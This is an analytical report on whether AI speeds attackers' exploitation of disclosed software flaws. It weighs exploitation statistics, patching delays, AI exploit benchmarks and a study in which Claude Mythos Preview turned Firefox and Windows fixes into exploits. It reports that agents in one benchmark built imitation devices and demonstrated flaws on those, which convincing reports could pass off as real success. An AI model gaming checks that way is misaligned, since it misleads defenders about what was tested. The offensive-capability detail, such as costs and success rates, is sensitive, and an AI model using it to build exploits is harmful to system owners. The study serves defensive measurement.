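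Google attributes most of the growth in exploited flaws to N-days, and a rough check supports this by a modest margin. Exploited flaws of all kinds rose from about 10.6 a month in 2025 to 17.6 in 2026, while Google's average for zero-days rose from 8 to 11. That implies attackers began exploiting two or three N-days a month in 2025 and six or seven in 2026, so N-days account for about four of the seven additional flaws a month. The check works only if the totals and the zero-day averages cover the same flaws.

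The doubling of N-day exploitation is the strongest sign in these data that something has changed for known flaws. Exploitation of flaws that Google rates as high risk rose even faster, from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. But more flaws were disclosed too. The one-in-431 figure implies about 61,000 disclosures between January and August, or 7,600 a month, about 50% more than in January. If January was typical of 2025, the total number of exploited flaws, which rose by two-thirds, grew only slightly faster than disclosures, and the odds that attackers will use any particular flaw have hardly changed. N-day exploitation outpaced disclosures by more, and AI help might explain that excess.

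According to the study's summary, AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. The researchers are more cautious about the reason for the N-day growth. They write that "it is possible" that attackers find it easier or more efficient to turn N-days into attacks quickly by using AI tools on patches, announcements and demonstration code than to discover new zero-days. They measured disclosures and attacks, but not how many of the attackers used AI.

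VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 look less alarming, with only 10% more exploited flaws than in the previous six months. The two organisations count different things. A third of the flaws VulnCheck counted were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and most of those were in WordPress add-ons. Its ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE entries fell from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%. VulnCheck warns that this could change, since attackers often start exploiting flaws months or years after disclosure.

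### How fast owners install the fixes

An earlier attack matters only if owners have not yet patched, and patching has become slower. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual study of break-ins, put the median time to patch a flaw fully at 43 days, up from 32 the year before, as quoted by the security news site CyberScoop. More than 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38%. The security company Qualys contributed more than a billion anonymous patching records to the study. Writing for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) says that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

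In October 2026, the rating agency Moody's reported that organisations typically take 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to use, and 107 days to patch the rest. The data date from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). Moody's warns that patching times may have changed since. Part of the gap between Verizon's 43 days and Moody's 87 probably arises because Verizon appears to count from when an organisation detects the flaw on its systems, and Moody's from disclosure.

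The choice between them affects total exposure much more than the amount AI adds. Using 87 days instead of 43 in the earlier calculation roughly doubles total exposure, but the extra exposure from an exploit on day 1 instead of day 30 rises only from 228,000 machine-days to about 257,000. As a percentage, that extra exposure falls from 60% to 26%. Where owners patch slowly, most of the exposure would have existed without AI.

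CISA now recommends patching within as little as three days when a flaw meets criteria such as evidence of attacks, exposure to the internet or ease of automation. Judging by VulnCheck's table, faster patching would have helped little with most of the 23% of flaws that attackers used on or before publication day. But 61% of the flaws in the 2026 data had no recorded attack until more than a month after publication. Patching at the median pace Verizon reported would have been in time for many of those, and patching within a week would have been in time for nearly all.

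### Is AI the cause?

Most of the fall in these series came too early for AI to explain it. Mandiant's average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop came by 2023. The Zero Day Clock's median fell by almost nine-tenths from 2018 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, though weaker models may have helped some attackers before then. But Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and that the vast majority still came from human and systemic failures.

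Attackers were already turning to zero-days in 2023. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier on Security, 2024) reports that most flaws on the Five Eyes intelligence alliance's 2023 list of the most exploited flaws began as zero-days, compared with fewer than half in 2022. Such a shift lowers any average time from disclosure to exploitation that includes zero-days. AI help with N-days could not have caused the shift, because zero-days have no published fix to study when attackers first exploit them.

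People also search for attacks much more intensively than they did in 2018. In its 2023 analysis, Mandiant suggested that better detection might be one reason for the rise in zero-days. VulnCheck added a large new source of attack reports in 2025, and that October it began recording attacks on decoy machines it runs with real flaws. It also links the jump in exploited flaws from 2024 to companies that had begun assigning many more CVE numbers to WordPress add-ons. Closer monitoring of a product finds more attacks and finds them sooner, so the series would show acceleration even if attackers had not changed.

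The dates of first exploitation are often guesses. Victims and investigators frequently don't publish the date, or give only a month or a quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. Errors of that size matter because the average time to exploit is now within a week or so of zero. The average also leaves out attacks that went unnoticed, an omission that affects zero-days most.

Factors other than AI may explain why attackers began exploiting N-days sooner. Google reports that Chinese-linked espionage groups have become good at developing exploits quickly and sharing them with otherwise separate groups, and that this has already narrowed the gap between disclosure and mass exploitation. Flashpoint blames researchers who publish working exploit code, which attackers combine with internet-wide scanning tools. Rapid7 attributes the speed-up partly to AI, but also to criminals who specialise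 in breaking into systems and selling the access.

In a 2023 analysis, Mandiant found no consistent relationship between the release of a public exploit and the timing of attacks. Attackers soon used a simple flaw in a WordPress payment add-on once exploit code was available. They took much longer to use a complicated flaw in Fortinet's network security software, although exploits came out promptly and the press covered it at once. The Cyentia Institute studied a much larger set of flaws and found that attacks started earlier when exploit code was available before the patch. Both findings can be true if public code speeds up attacks on average but the difficulty of the flaw matters more.

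AI has certainly affected one thing people measure, the publication of exploit code. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers, 16.5% more coverage than a year earlier, and attributes much of the growth to AI-generated demonstration code. Some of that code is misleading or does not work. By VulnCheck's count, attackers used only about 1% of the year's flaws before the year ended. A dashboard that measures the time until exploit code is first published will show shorter times as people post more AI-written code, even if attackers never use it.

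In 2026, the first-month attacks tracked by VulnCheck and the N-days tracked by Google both rose at about the time models became much more capable, as we would expect if AI were helping attackers. A surge in disclosures would also produce this rise, and defenders found many of the disclosed flaws with AI, including the BeyondTrust flaw that attackers used within four days. If the surge explains the rise, AI would still have contributed to the harm, but by adding to the stock of known flaws rather than by speeding up attacks on them. I think the older trend is very weak evidence for an AI effect, and the 2026 figures are moderate evidence for one of uncertain size.

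### What data would tell the causes apart

A better series would cover only N-days and measure the time from the patch to the first confirmed attack. It would group flaws by month of disclosure and follow each group for the same period, say 90 days, so that 2026 could be compared fairly with 2023. It would also use a fixed set of sensors, such as decoy machines running the same products throughout, so that better detection would not be mistaken for faster attacks. None of the series above does all of this.

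The competing explanations also predict different patterns. If AI is the cause, the skill it supplies should matter most for flaws that are hard to exploit. The delay before exploitation of complicated flaws should shrink towards the delay for simple ones, and attacks should become more common on flaws with no public exploit. If groups are sharing exploits, several of them should start using the same code on the same flaw within days of each other. If detection has improved, researchers should find more attacks on old flaws as well as new ones, and the apparent speed-up should be greatest in products they have only recently begun to monitor.

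Timing could also help show whether AI is the cause. Attackers can't use a model that only selected companies have, so any acceleration due to AI should follow the release of models that attackers can get, especially open-weight ones. An acceleration that began well before such a release would need another explanation. Moody's cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that open-weight models trail the most capable ones in cyber ability by four to seven months.

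Better, more direct evidence would come from matching the exploits that investigators sometimes recover with AI companies' records of what people asked their models to do. Doing this for even a hundred N-day attacks would show how many of the attackers had AI help. To work out how many would have succeeded without it, researchers would also need to know what the same groups could do before they had AI.

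## Can AI reproduce a flaw from its public description?

Records of real attacks rarely show whether the attacker had AI help. Laboratory tests avoid this problem by giving an AI model a disclosed flaw, usually with a copy of the vulnerable software, and checking whether it can trigger or exploit the flaw. On the largest such test, the best score rose from about one flaw in five in 2025 to more than four in five in 2026. But a high score does not establish that AI adds to what an attacker can do, because few of these tests measure what a person could have done with a search engine instead.

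### The 87% result and its critics

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested ten language models on 15 flaws in open-source software. ("One-day" is another term for N-day.) Each model ran as an agent that could browse the web, run commands and write files without a person directing each step. OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given the CVE description. The other nine models exploited none. Two free vulnerability scanners also failed, although such scanners cannot handle several of the flaws tested. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one (7%).

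The 87% success rate is the share of flaws exploited in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 on average, or $8.80 per success. On a live system, unlike in a test environment, each failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice.

Within weeks, the security specialist Chris Rohlf replied in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), which reported finding public exploits for 11 of the flaws. Most were a few lines long, and the US National Vulnerability Database linked to them. Since the agent could search the web, it had probably retrieved other people's code. Rohlf gave GPT-4 the bare description of one flaw and it failed, because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 was good at combining existing material but had not shown that it could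 write exploits. Outsiders could not settle the question, because Fang and colleagues did not release their prompts, their code or the model's outputs.

Memorisation cannot explain all of GPT-4's successes in the 2024 paper. Eleven of the flaws (not necessarily the same 11) became public after its training data ended, and it exploited nine of them. It could still have found those answers online. Fang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Rohlf's objection.

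Rohlf's count allows a rough estimate of uplift. If an attacker could have used the 11 public exploits without AI, GPT-4 added something only on the other four flaws. It exploited 13 of the 15 flaws in total, so it must have exploited at least two of those four. That puts the uplift between 13% and 27% of the sample. The range is too low for attackers who can't get a public exploit to work on their own, and too high if Rohlf missed some public exploit code.

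Shanchieh Yang, a researcher whom Gregory (2024) interviewed for IBM, saw language models as a co-pilot for hacking that still needs human instruction, and asked how professionals would have done on the same flaws. On a security mailing list, Koshy (2024) thought the speed of exploits relative to patching is what matters, and expected patching to fall behind. On that view, an agent that only finds and runs public code can still add harm by saving attackers time.

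### Larger tests in 2025

Fang and several co-authors later helped build a larger test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which contains 40 critical flaws in web applications. This time they published the data and code. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing service found in 188 open-source projects. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents CVE-GENIE, a system built to reproduce published flaws in bulk, mainly to supply researchers with test cases.

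| Test | Flaws | What the AI received | What counted as success | Best result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 15, mostly in web software | CVE description and web search | An exploit that the researchers judged to work | 87% in five attempts, 40% in one | $3.52 per attempt |
| Zhu and colleagues | 40, critical, in web applications | Short description from the National Vulnerability Database | Any of eight set attacks, such as logging in as administrator | 13% or 25% in five attempts | $0.70–1.70 per flaw |
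| Wang and colleagues | 1,507, in C and C++ programs | Short description, source code and a running copy | An input that crashes the old version and not the fixed one | 17.9%, or 22.0% on a sample of 300 | About $2 per flaw |
| Ullah and colleagues | 841, from June 2024 to May 2025 | CVE entry and source code, plus the advisory, patch and public demonstration code where available | A working exploit that passes an automatic check | 51% | $2.77 per flaw |

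GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws in the 2024 test, while a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o, exploited at most 25% in CVE-Bench. The 2024 sample was tiny and, as Rohlf showed, full of flaws with simple public exploits, so the lower score does not mean that GPT-4o was worse. The percentages depend on the choice of flaws as much as on the AI's ability.

Zhu and colleagues report their main figure inconsistently. Their introduction gives 13% for agents that had the description, while their results give 25% with it and 13% without. They also report that their best agent did better without the description than with it, which is hard to reconcile with either version. The safest reading is that GPT-4o exploited between an eighth and a quarter of the flaws. The best agent could do better without a description because it sometimes found an easier flaw in the same application, and the scoring counted any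 successful attack. A success therefore did not always mean that an agent had reproduced the described flaw. In one case, an agent that had the description exploited a different flaw.

CyberGym has a stricter criterion and also varies how much information the agent gets. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws from the source code alone and about 9.4% when also given a description (median length 24 words). Adding the crash location or the patch raised the success rate much further. The agents did best on flaws that a very short input could trigger. They succeeded on only about a tenth of the flaws that needed an input longer than 100 bytes, which made up two-thirds of the test.

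CVE-GENIE's 51% comes from a much more varied sample, covering 22 programming languages. But it is a poor measure of what AI can do from a description alone, because the system also received patches and public demonstration code when they existed. Its 428 successes therefore include some flaws that someone had already shown how to trigger. They also depended on several cooperating agents. OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, could not complete the whole process for a single flaw when working alone.

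*LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 agents on three flaws, then the best three on 80 flaws in web software. The agents did reasonably well on flaws in single code libraries but consistently failed on flaws in web services that need several components, such as a database and a login system, to run together. Often an agent could run the exploit code but not trigger the flaw, because it had not set up the service properly. Performance fell by more than a third when the agents had incomplete login information.

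These papers' estimates of how long a human expert needs to reproduce a flaw vary widely. Fang and colleagues assumed half an hour per flaw, or $25 at $50 an hour. Zhu and colleagues spent 5 to 24 hours on each of theirs, including setting up the application, which would cost $250 to $1,200 at the same wage. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mu and others for an estimate of about five hours. Ullah and colleagues cite the same study for 3,600 hours on 368 flaws, or nearly ten hours each. The half-hour estimate was probably far too low except for flaws with a ready-made exploit.

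Low success rates are also less reassuring when attempts are so cheap. The National Vulnerability Database tracked more than 40,000 flaws in 2025. Trying to reproduce each one once with CVE-GENIE would cost about $110,000, although the system needs source code, so it could not work on most commercial products.

### What changed in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% on the CyberGym test with one attempt per flaw, according to *CyberGym*, an online summary of Anthropic's results that shares the test's name. Among earlier Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Sonnet 4.6 scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. In the full run of Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 17.9%. They stopped their agents after 100 steps, so part of the rise may come from longer runs, but a change of this size must mainly reflect better models. Scores on CVE-Bench rose from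 about 10% in March 2025 to 90% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents.

Rohlf wrote in 2024 that there was little evidence that models could exploit complex flaws, which was a fair judgement then but is now out of date. The ability has also spread. In the 2024 test only GPT-4 exploited anything, whereas the top nine models in Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) on 5 November scored within six percentage points of one another. The leader, Wonder, scored 80.4% at $3.66 per test, and MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at five cents. CyberBench tests the related skill of finding and patching bugs, so its scores are not directly comparable with CyberGym's.

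High scores can hide differences between models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare them. These tests therefore showed little difference between the two, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

The highest valid score on CyberGym is unclear. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks and found inconsistent materials in 338 of them (22.4%). In 110 cases, the description and the patch both pointed to a different defect from the one behind the reference crash. If Mythos Preview's 83% score is right, it passed about 1,250 tasks, but only 1,169 have consistent materials. At least 80 of its passes therefore came from tasks with inconsistent materials. Some of these passes may be genuine, but a pass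 shows only that an input crashed the old version and not the new one, which doesn't prove that the model triggered the described flaw.

A model's test score may also overstate what an ordinary customer can get it to do. For example, Anthropic sells the general-use version of its September 2026 model, Claude Fable 5.1, with safeguards that block certain cybersecurity tasks, according to the company's *System Card* (2026).

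### Answers in the training data or on the web

A model tested on disclosed flaws may succeed by remembering the answer. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing each model's results on flaws from before and after the end of its training data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier flaws and 12.5% of the later ones, and none of the four models showed a statistically significant difference.

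The later groups were small, however. Claude's 12.5% is 11 flaws out of 88, which is compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 21%. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, which could be chance or could mean that it had memorized some of the earlier flaws. The check gets harder with every new model. The most recent flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so the training data of the models that scored highest in 2026 may well include all of the benchmark's flaws.

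Hacking contests offer a cleaner comparison, since organisers write new puzzles for each event. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes a study in which AI agents solved 14.4% of a reused set of contest puzzles but only 6.3% of the puzzles in live contests, though the live puzzles may have been harder. In the same study, an agent's score rose from 12.59% to 24.07% when it was given web search, and several of its answers came from published solutions. Rohlf suspected this effect in 2024.

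Whether web search spoils a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. Real attackers have the web, so testing an agent with web search shows more realistically what AI makes possible. To isolate what the AI adds, researchers would have to compare that agent with a person who has only the web. None of the four tests in the table includes that comparison, and the scanners in the 2024 paper are a weak substitute because they do not search for published exploits to match a new description.

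Researchers could largely assess AI's uplift without recruiting human participants. They could check whether each flaw had public exploit code on the day of the test, as Rohlf did by hand, and report success rates separately for flaws with and without it. A high success rate on flaws without such code would be much stronger evidence of uplift.

### From a test environment to a live target

CyberGym tests only whether an agent can trigger a crash. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests whether agents can turn 898 known flaws that somebody has already triggered into full exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of them (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%), according to ThreatCluster's *AI Agents Successfully Exploit Real-World Vulnerabilities in ExploitGym Benchmark* (2026). The two tests use different flaws, and ExploitGym includes well-defended software such as the core of the Linux operating system, so the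 gap between 83% on CyberGym and 17% on ExploitGym is only a rough guide. Still, treating a reproduction score as the share of flaws that AI can weaponise would overestimate the danger several times over.

Preparing the target is another obstacle that most tests remove. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the CVE numbers of 30 flaws in routers, cameras and similar devices. The agents had to find the right version of the device's built-in software, get it running on an ordinary computer and trigger the flaw there. Five models tried each flaw three times, and at least one attempt succeeded in only 8 of the 150 pairings of a flaw with a model (5.3%). GLM-5.2 accounted for five of the eight and GPT-5.5 for one.

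In 204 of the 450 runs (45.3%), the agent wrote an imitation of the vulnerable device and demonstrated the flaw on that. The reports often looked convincing, and a grader that checked only for a successful demonstration would have accepted many of them, so high scores from tests that don't check the real target are suspect. A defender who relied on such a report might wrongly believe that a device was vulnerable, or that a test had been thorough.

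The 5.3% understates the danger from a capable attacker in one respect, because someone who owns the router or can reach thousands like it over the internet doesn't need to recreate it on a computer. On the other hand, the laboratory has no firewall, no unfamiliar configuration and nobody watching for intruders.

The choice of flaws also limits how far these results apply. Fang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues used only open-source software and dropped every flaw they could not reproduce themselves. Liu and colleagues also excluded large projects. But attackers often target commercial products such as Microsoft Exchange, SharePoint and Fortinet's security software, for which outsiders have no source code. Success rates on small open-source projects may not carry over to these products.

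### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps is to give people the same security tasks with and without it. No published trial seems to have done this for exploiting known flaws. The closest studies either lack a control group or are about something else.

In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed one undergraduate without hacking experience who used an AI system on puzzles from a national security competition. The student explored many strategies with the system and spent little time on each. Because this was a single case without a comparison, we can't tell how far the student would have got with tutorials and a search engine. Schachner presents it as a study of learning.

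*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports a trial with a proper control group, but on a defensive task. Administrators managed the rules that decide who may log in to an organisation's systems, some with an AI agent built for the purpose. Those with the agent were 48% more accurate and, at equal accuracy, 43% faster. Accuracy more than tripled for spotting missing protections, while for merging overlapping rules it improved less but the work took 60% less time. These were professionals using a specialised tool, so the results are weak evidence about a novice with a stolen password list or about a general chatbot. The wide variation between tasks is also a reason not to apply a single uplift figure from one kind of security work to another.

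A trial on known flaws would need to use recently disclosed ones, so that the model could not have memorised them, and record which had public exploits. One group would work with a search engine and the public exploit archives, and the other with the same tools plus AI. To reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 30% to 50%, the trial would need about 93 people in each group. If each person spent five hours on one flaw at $50 an hour, the wages would come to about $46,500. For comparison, Wang and colleagues spent more than $40,000 on access to AI models for CyberGym.

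## Can AI turn a published fix into an exploit before users install it?

In Anthropic's own tests, AI could do this for about two in five flaws. Most of the benchmarks in the previous section gave an AI model a short description of a flaw. A fix reveals more because the change points to the flaw. People used fixes to find flaws and build exploits long before today's AI. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of AI agents that reproduce flaws in the Linux operating system from their patches, cites a 2009 conference talk about making exploits by comparing program files. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how much AI speeds up this work.

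### What the models achieved

Xiao and colleagues tested the models on 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages, and on 21 flaws from January and February 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each model had three attempts at each flaw. The models had no internet access, so they could not copy a published exploit, as GPT-4 may have done in the 2024 test. The Windows flaws became public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have remembered them.

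| Model | Firefox flaws triggered (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows flaws triggered (of 21) | Windows exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 0 | not given | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not given | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

On Firefox, Mythos Preview triggered its first flaw in about 12 minutes and 13 flaws within 40 minutes, roughly half the time Opus 4.8 needed for 11. The fourteenth took about three hours. Opus 4.8 got its first result sooner, after eight minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*. Mythos Preview was also more reliable. When Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 attempts at each of 18 flaws, it triggered seven of them every time, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one.

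The models differed much more in how well they turned a flaw into an exploit after triggering it. Mythos Preview wrote its first working Firefox exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours, compared with two for Opus 4.8. An exploit counted only if it worked on the old version of the engine and failed on the repaired one.

Windows was the harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Mythos Preview triggered its first Windows flaw after 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees. It then turned eight of them into full exploits, each giving an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The exploits cost $15,700, about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 came close several times but never finished an exploit.

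Some press reports got these results wrong. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* credited Mythos Preview with exploits for 18 Windows flaws, but 18 is the number of flaws it triggered. SecurityWeek reported that the eight Windows exploits took 18 hours, while Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* gave 5.7 hours for the slowest. That figure is close to the six hours the model needed to trigger the flaws, so Axios probably attached it to the wrong result.

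All these times make the models look a little faster than they are. Xiao and colleagues report the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, and for Firefox they add the fastest time for triggering the flaw to the fastest time for writing the exploit. They also appear to time each flaw separately, as if the model worked on all of them at once. Someone who can pay for many copies of a model could work that way, but a single copy working through the flaws one at a time would need much longer.

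In the June tests, Mythos Preview fully exploited 8 of 21 Windows flaws, or 38%, but the sample is so small that the true rate for similar flaws could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 62%. The same model exploited only 17% of the flaws in ExploitGym. The two results don't contradict each other, because the flaws differ, but a rate from 39 fixes in two products isn't a reliable guide to software in general.

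### How long the fixes took to arrive

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so a fix appears in the published source code before Mozilla ships it in an update. For the 18 fixes in the study, the median wait was 19 days. During that time the flaw is like an N-day in that anyone can study the fix in the source code, but like a zero-day in that users have no update to install. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have had its first exploit within an hour of the fix appearing, 18 days before Mozilla released Firefox 148.

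That calculation assumes the attacker knows at once which change to study. Xiao and colleagues gave the model each security fix separately, together with Mozilla's severity rating. An attacker following the source code would first have to pick out the security fixes from the other changes, and they did not measure how long that takes. Mozilla has also since shortened the wait by moving its small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one, though a week is still much longer than 12 hours.

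Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly because it is close to the best case for defenders. The browser downloads updates by itself, and the user only has to restart it.

Microsoft releases most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of each month and the most urgent ones sooner. Users can install a fix the day it is released. The delay in installing fixes arises mostly inside organisations, which test updates before installing them everywhere because a faulty one can stop people working. Xiao and colleagues use Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates in stages, as their example of fast patching. The service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices, and it forces a restart on day 11.

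Many organisations are slower to install updates. Microsoft found that fewer than half of a sample of business devices had installed an update two weeks after its release, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft's 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026).

When exploits appear sooner, organisations that patch within a week or two lose the good chance they had of finishing before attacks started. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 machines on Autopatch, and all of them wait for the forced restart on day 11. If an exploit appears on day 30, none of the machines are still vulnerable. If it appears on day 1, all of them are exposed for ten days, which adds 100,000 machine-days of exposure where there was none before. With the slower patching in the earlier example, the same change added 228,000 machine-days to an existing 382,000. Slow patchers therefore gain more exposure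 in total, but they were already heavily exposed.

Microsoft has kept its monthly release schedule. In May, Microsoft (2026) said that the releases were growing because AI was finding more flaws, but that the release date would stay the same. Hinnant (2026), writing for the company in *Building a risk-based patching response for Windows Server*, says that a default 30-day window for installing updates can be too long for flaws that are high-risk or already under attack, but advises against installing every update immediately because an untested one can break a critical service. Following this advice requires customers to tell the urgent fixes from the rest, and the October release alone contained more than 1,400 fixes, according to iTnews' *Microsoft floats "risk cohorts" as patch load hits record size*.

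### Microsoft's exploitability ratings

Since 2008 Microsoft has published an Exploitability Index to help customers choose which fixes to install first. Microsoft's *Predicting the future* (2008) announced it as guidance on how likely somebody was to develop working exploit code for a flaw. When the index started, a Microsoft employee wrote that only about 30% of flaws in the company's products ever had exploit code written for them. The index now has four ratings, which Microsoft defines roughly as follows.

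| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0, exploitation detected | Microsoft knows that someone has already exploited the flaw |
| 1, exploitation more likely | An attacker could write an exploit that works consistently, and attackers have used this type of flaw before |
| 2, exploitation less likely | An exploit is possible but hard to write or unreliable, and Microsoft sees no recent trend of attacks on this type of flaw |
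| 3, exploitation unlikely | A fully working exploit is unlikely to appear in real attacks, and Microsoft has seen none on this type of flaw |

Microsoft rates a flaw by looking at what attackers have recently done with similar flaws and estimating how much effort a reliable exploit would take to build. It recommends installing every update but tells customers they may leave lower-rated ones until later, so the rating can affect how long a flaw stays unpatched. Sophos' *July Patch Tuesday only feels endless* counted 575 fixes in the July 2026 release, but only 44 flaws that attackers would probably exploit within 30 days.

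Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the June study "less likely" or "unlikely" to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of these 14 and five of the other seven, so it did no worse on the lower-rated flaws. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that Microsoft's ratings are calibrated to human researchers and may have to change.

The finding undermines the ratings less than it seems to, because Microsoft does not try to predict whether somebody can trigger a flaw. Its definition of "unlikely" expressly allows for code that triggers the flaw and causes abnormal behaviour but does little more. Mythos Preview also wrote a full exploit for one flaw that Microsoft had rated "unlikely", which bears more directly on the rating but still shows only that someone could build the exploit. Microsoft points out that attackers may never use a flaw, even one that is easy to exploit reliably.

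Still, AI undermines the part of the rating based on how hard a flaw is to exploit. Microsoft ranks a flaw lower when an exploit would require expertise that most attackers lack. If a model can supply that expertise for about $2,000, Microsoft has to rely on what it has already seen attackers do. The ratings can also go out of date, because Microsoft corrects them only during the first month after a release, on the assumption that most customers have made their decisions by then. If a better model makes a flaw easy to exploit six months later, the flaw keeps its old rating, even though some machines may still lack the fix.

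So far the number of Microsoft flaws under attack has not risen. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft flaws from January to November 2026, 4.7 times the 2025 figure. Microsoft marked 21 of them as exploited, compared with 23 in 2025. In *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities* (Kapko, 2026), Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable said that AI was creating "larger haystacks" without finding more needles.

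These counts are reassuring about zero-days but much less informative about N-days. If Microsoft treats the "exploited" mark as it treats the ratings, it records only attacks it learns of before the fix comes out or within the following month. The total would then miss an attacker who builds an exploit from the fix and uses it in the third month. Microsoft's labels can also leave out what is already known. Zero Day Initiative, a group that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, complained in *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) that Microsoft had listed the exploit for a SharePoint flaw as being of unknown maturity, even though the group had given Microsoft a working exploit.

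### Is this evidence of uplift?

Xiao and colleagues compared the models with past cases rather than giving the same fixes to human specialists, so they did not directly measure how long people would have taken. Besides WannaCry, they cite Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in widely used network equipment, for which a public exploit took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more.

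These are poor substitutes for a control group because they measure the calendar time until an attack or a public exploit appeared, including time when nobody was trying. WannaCry's makers also did not work from the fix. Nine of Mandiant's 25 flaws took less than a month, so some attackers were fast before AI could help them. A fair test would give a few experienced people the same 39 fixes and time them. The models would very probably be faster, but nobody knows whether by a factor of three or a hundred.

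Mythos Preview also saves less money than it appears to. At the wage of $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed, the roughly $2,000 each exploit costs would pay a person for 40 hours, so the model is cheaper only if the person would need more than a working week. People who can write Windows kernel exploits surely charge more than $50 an hour, which favours the model. Its bigger advantage is volume, since a customer with $15,700 can have eight exploits the next day, while a person writes them one at a time.

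Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in one afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise, but their data support a weaker claim. Mythos Preview exploited fewer than half of the Windows flaws, took most of a day and cost nearly $16,000. The study also didn't test whether someone without expertise could do this, because specialists ran it and built both the test environment and the automatic checks that signaled to the model when it had succeeded. A beginner would have had to do without both or get a model to build them.

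A typical criminal in June 2026 could not have bought what the study tested. Mythos Preview, the only model that produced Windows exploits, was not on public sale. Anthropic's other models were, but Xiao and colleagues tested them with their safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. The study is better read as a forecast of what attackers will be able to do once they get comparable models. If the UK AI Security Institute is right that open-weight models trail the best ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, models comparable to Mythos Preview, announced in April, would have become downloadable between August and November 2026.

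Neither set of exploits amounts to a complete attack. All 21 Windows flaws help only an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. For example, an intruder who has tricked an employee into opening a malicious file could use one to take full control of the computer. The Firefox exploits worked against the browser's script engine running on its own. In the full browser, an attacker would normally need a second flaw to get past the sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. Neither sample included flaws that let an attacker into a server directly over the internet, such as those in Exchange.

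*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the independent security blog flyingpenguin, had already criticized an earlier Anthropic test for using the script engine in a container and not Firefox itself. The post also objected that another model had found the crashes beforehand, so Mythos Preview only had to build on them. The first objection also applies to the June study, in which Xiao and colleagues say they used the engine alone because it made the results simple to check. The second does not, because in June Mythos Preview had to work out for itself how to trigger each flaw.

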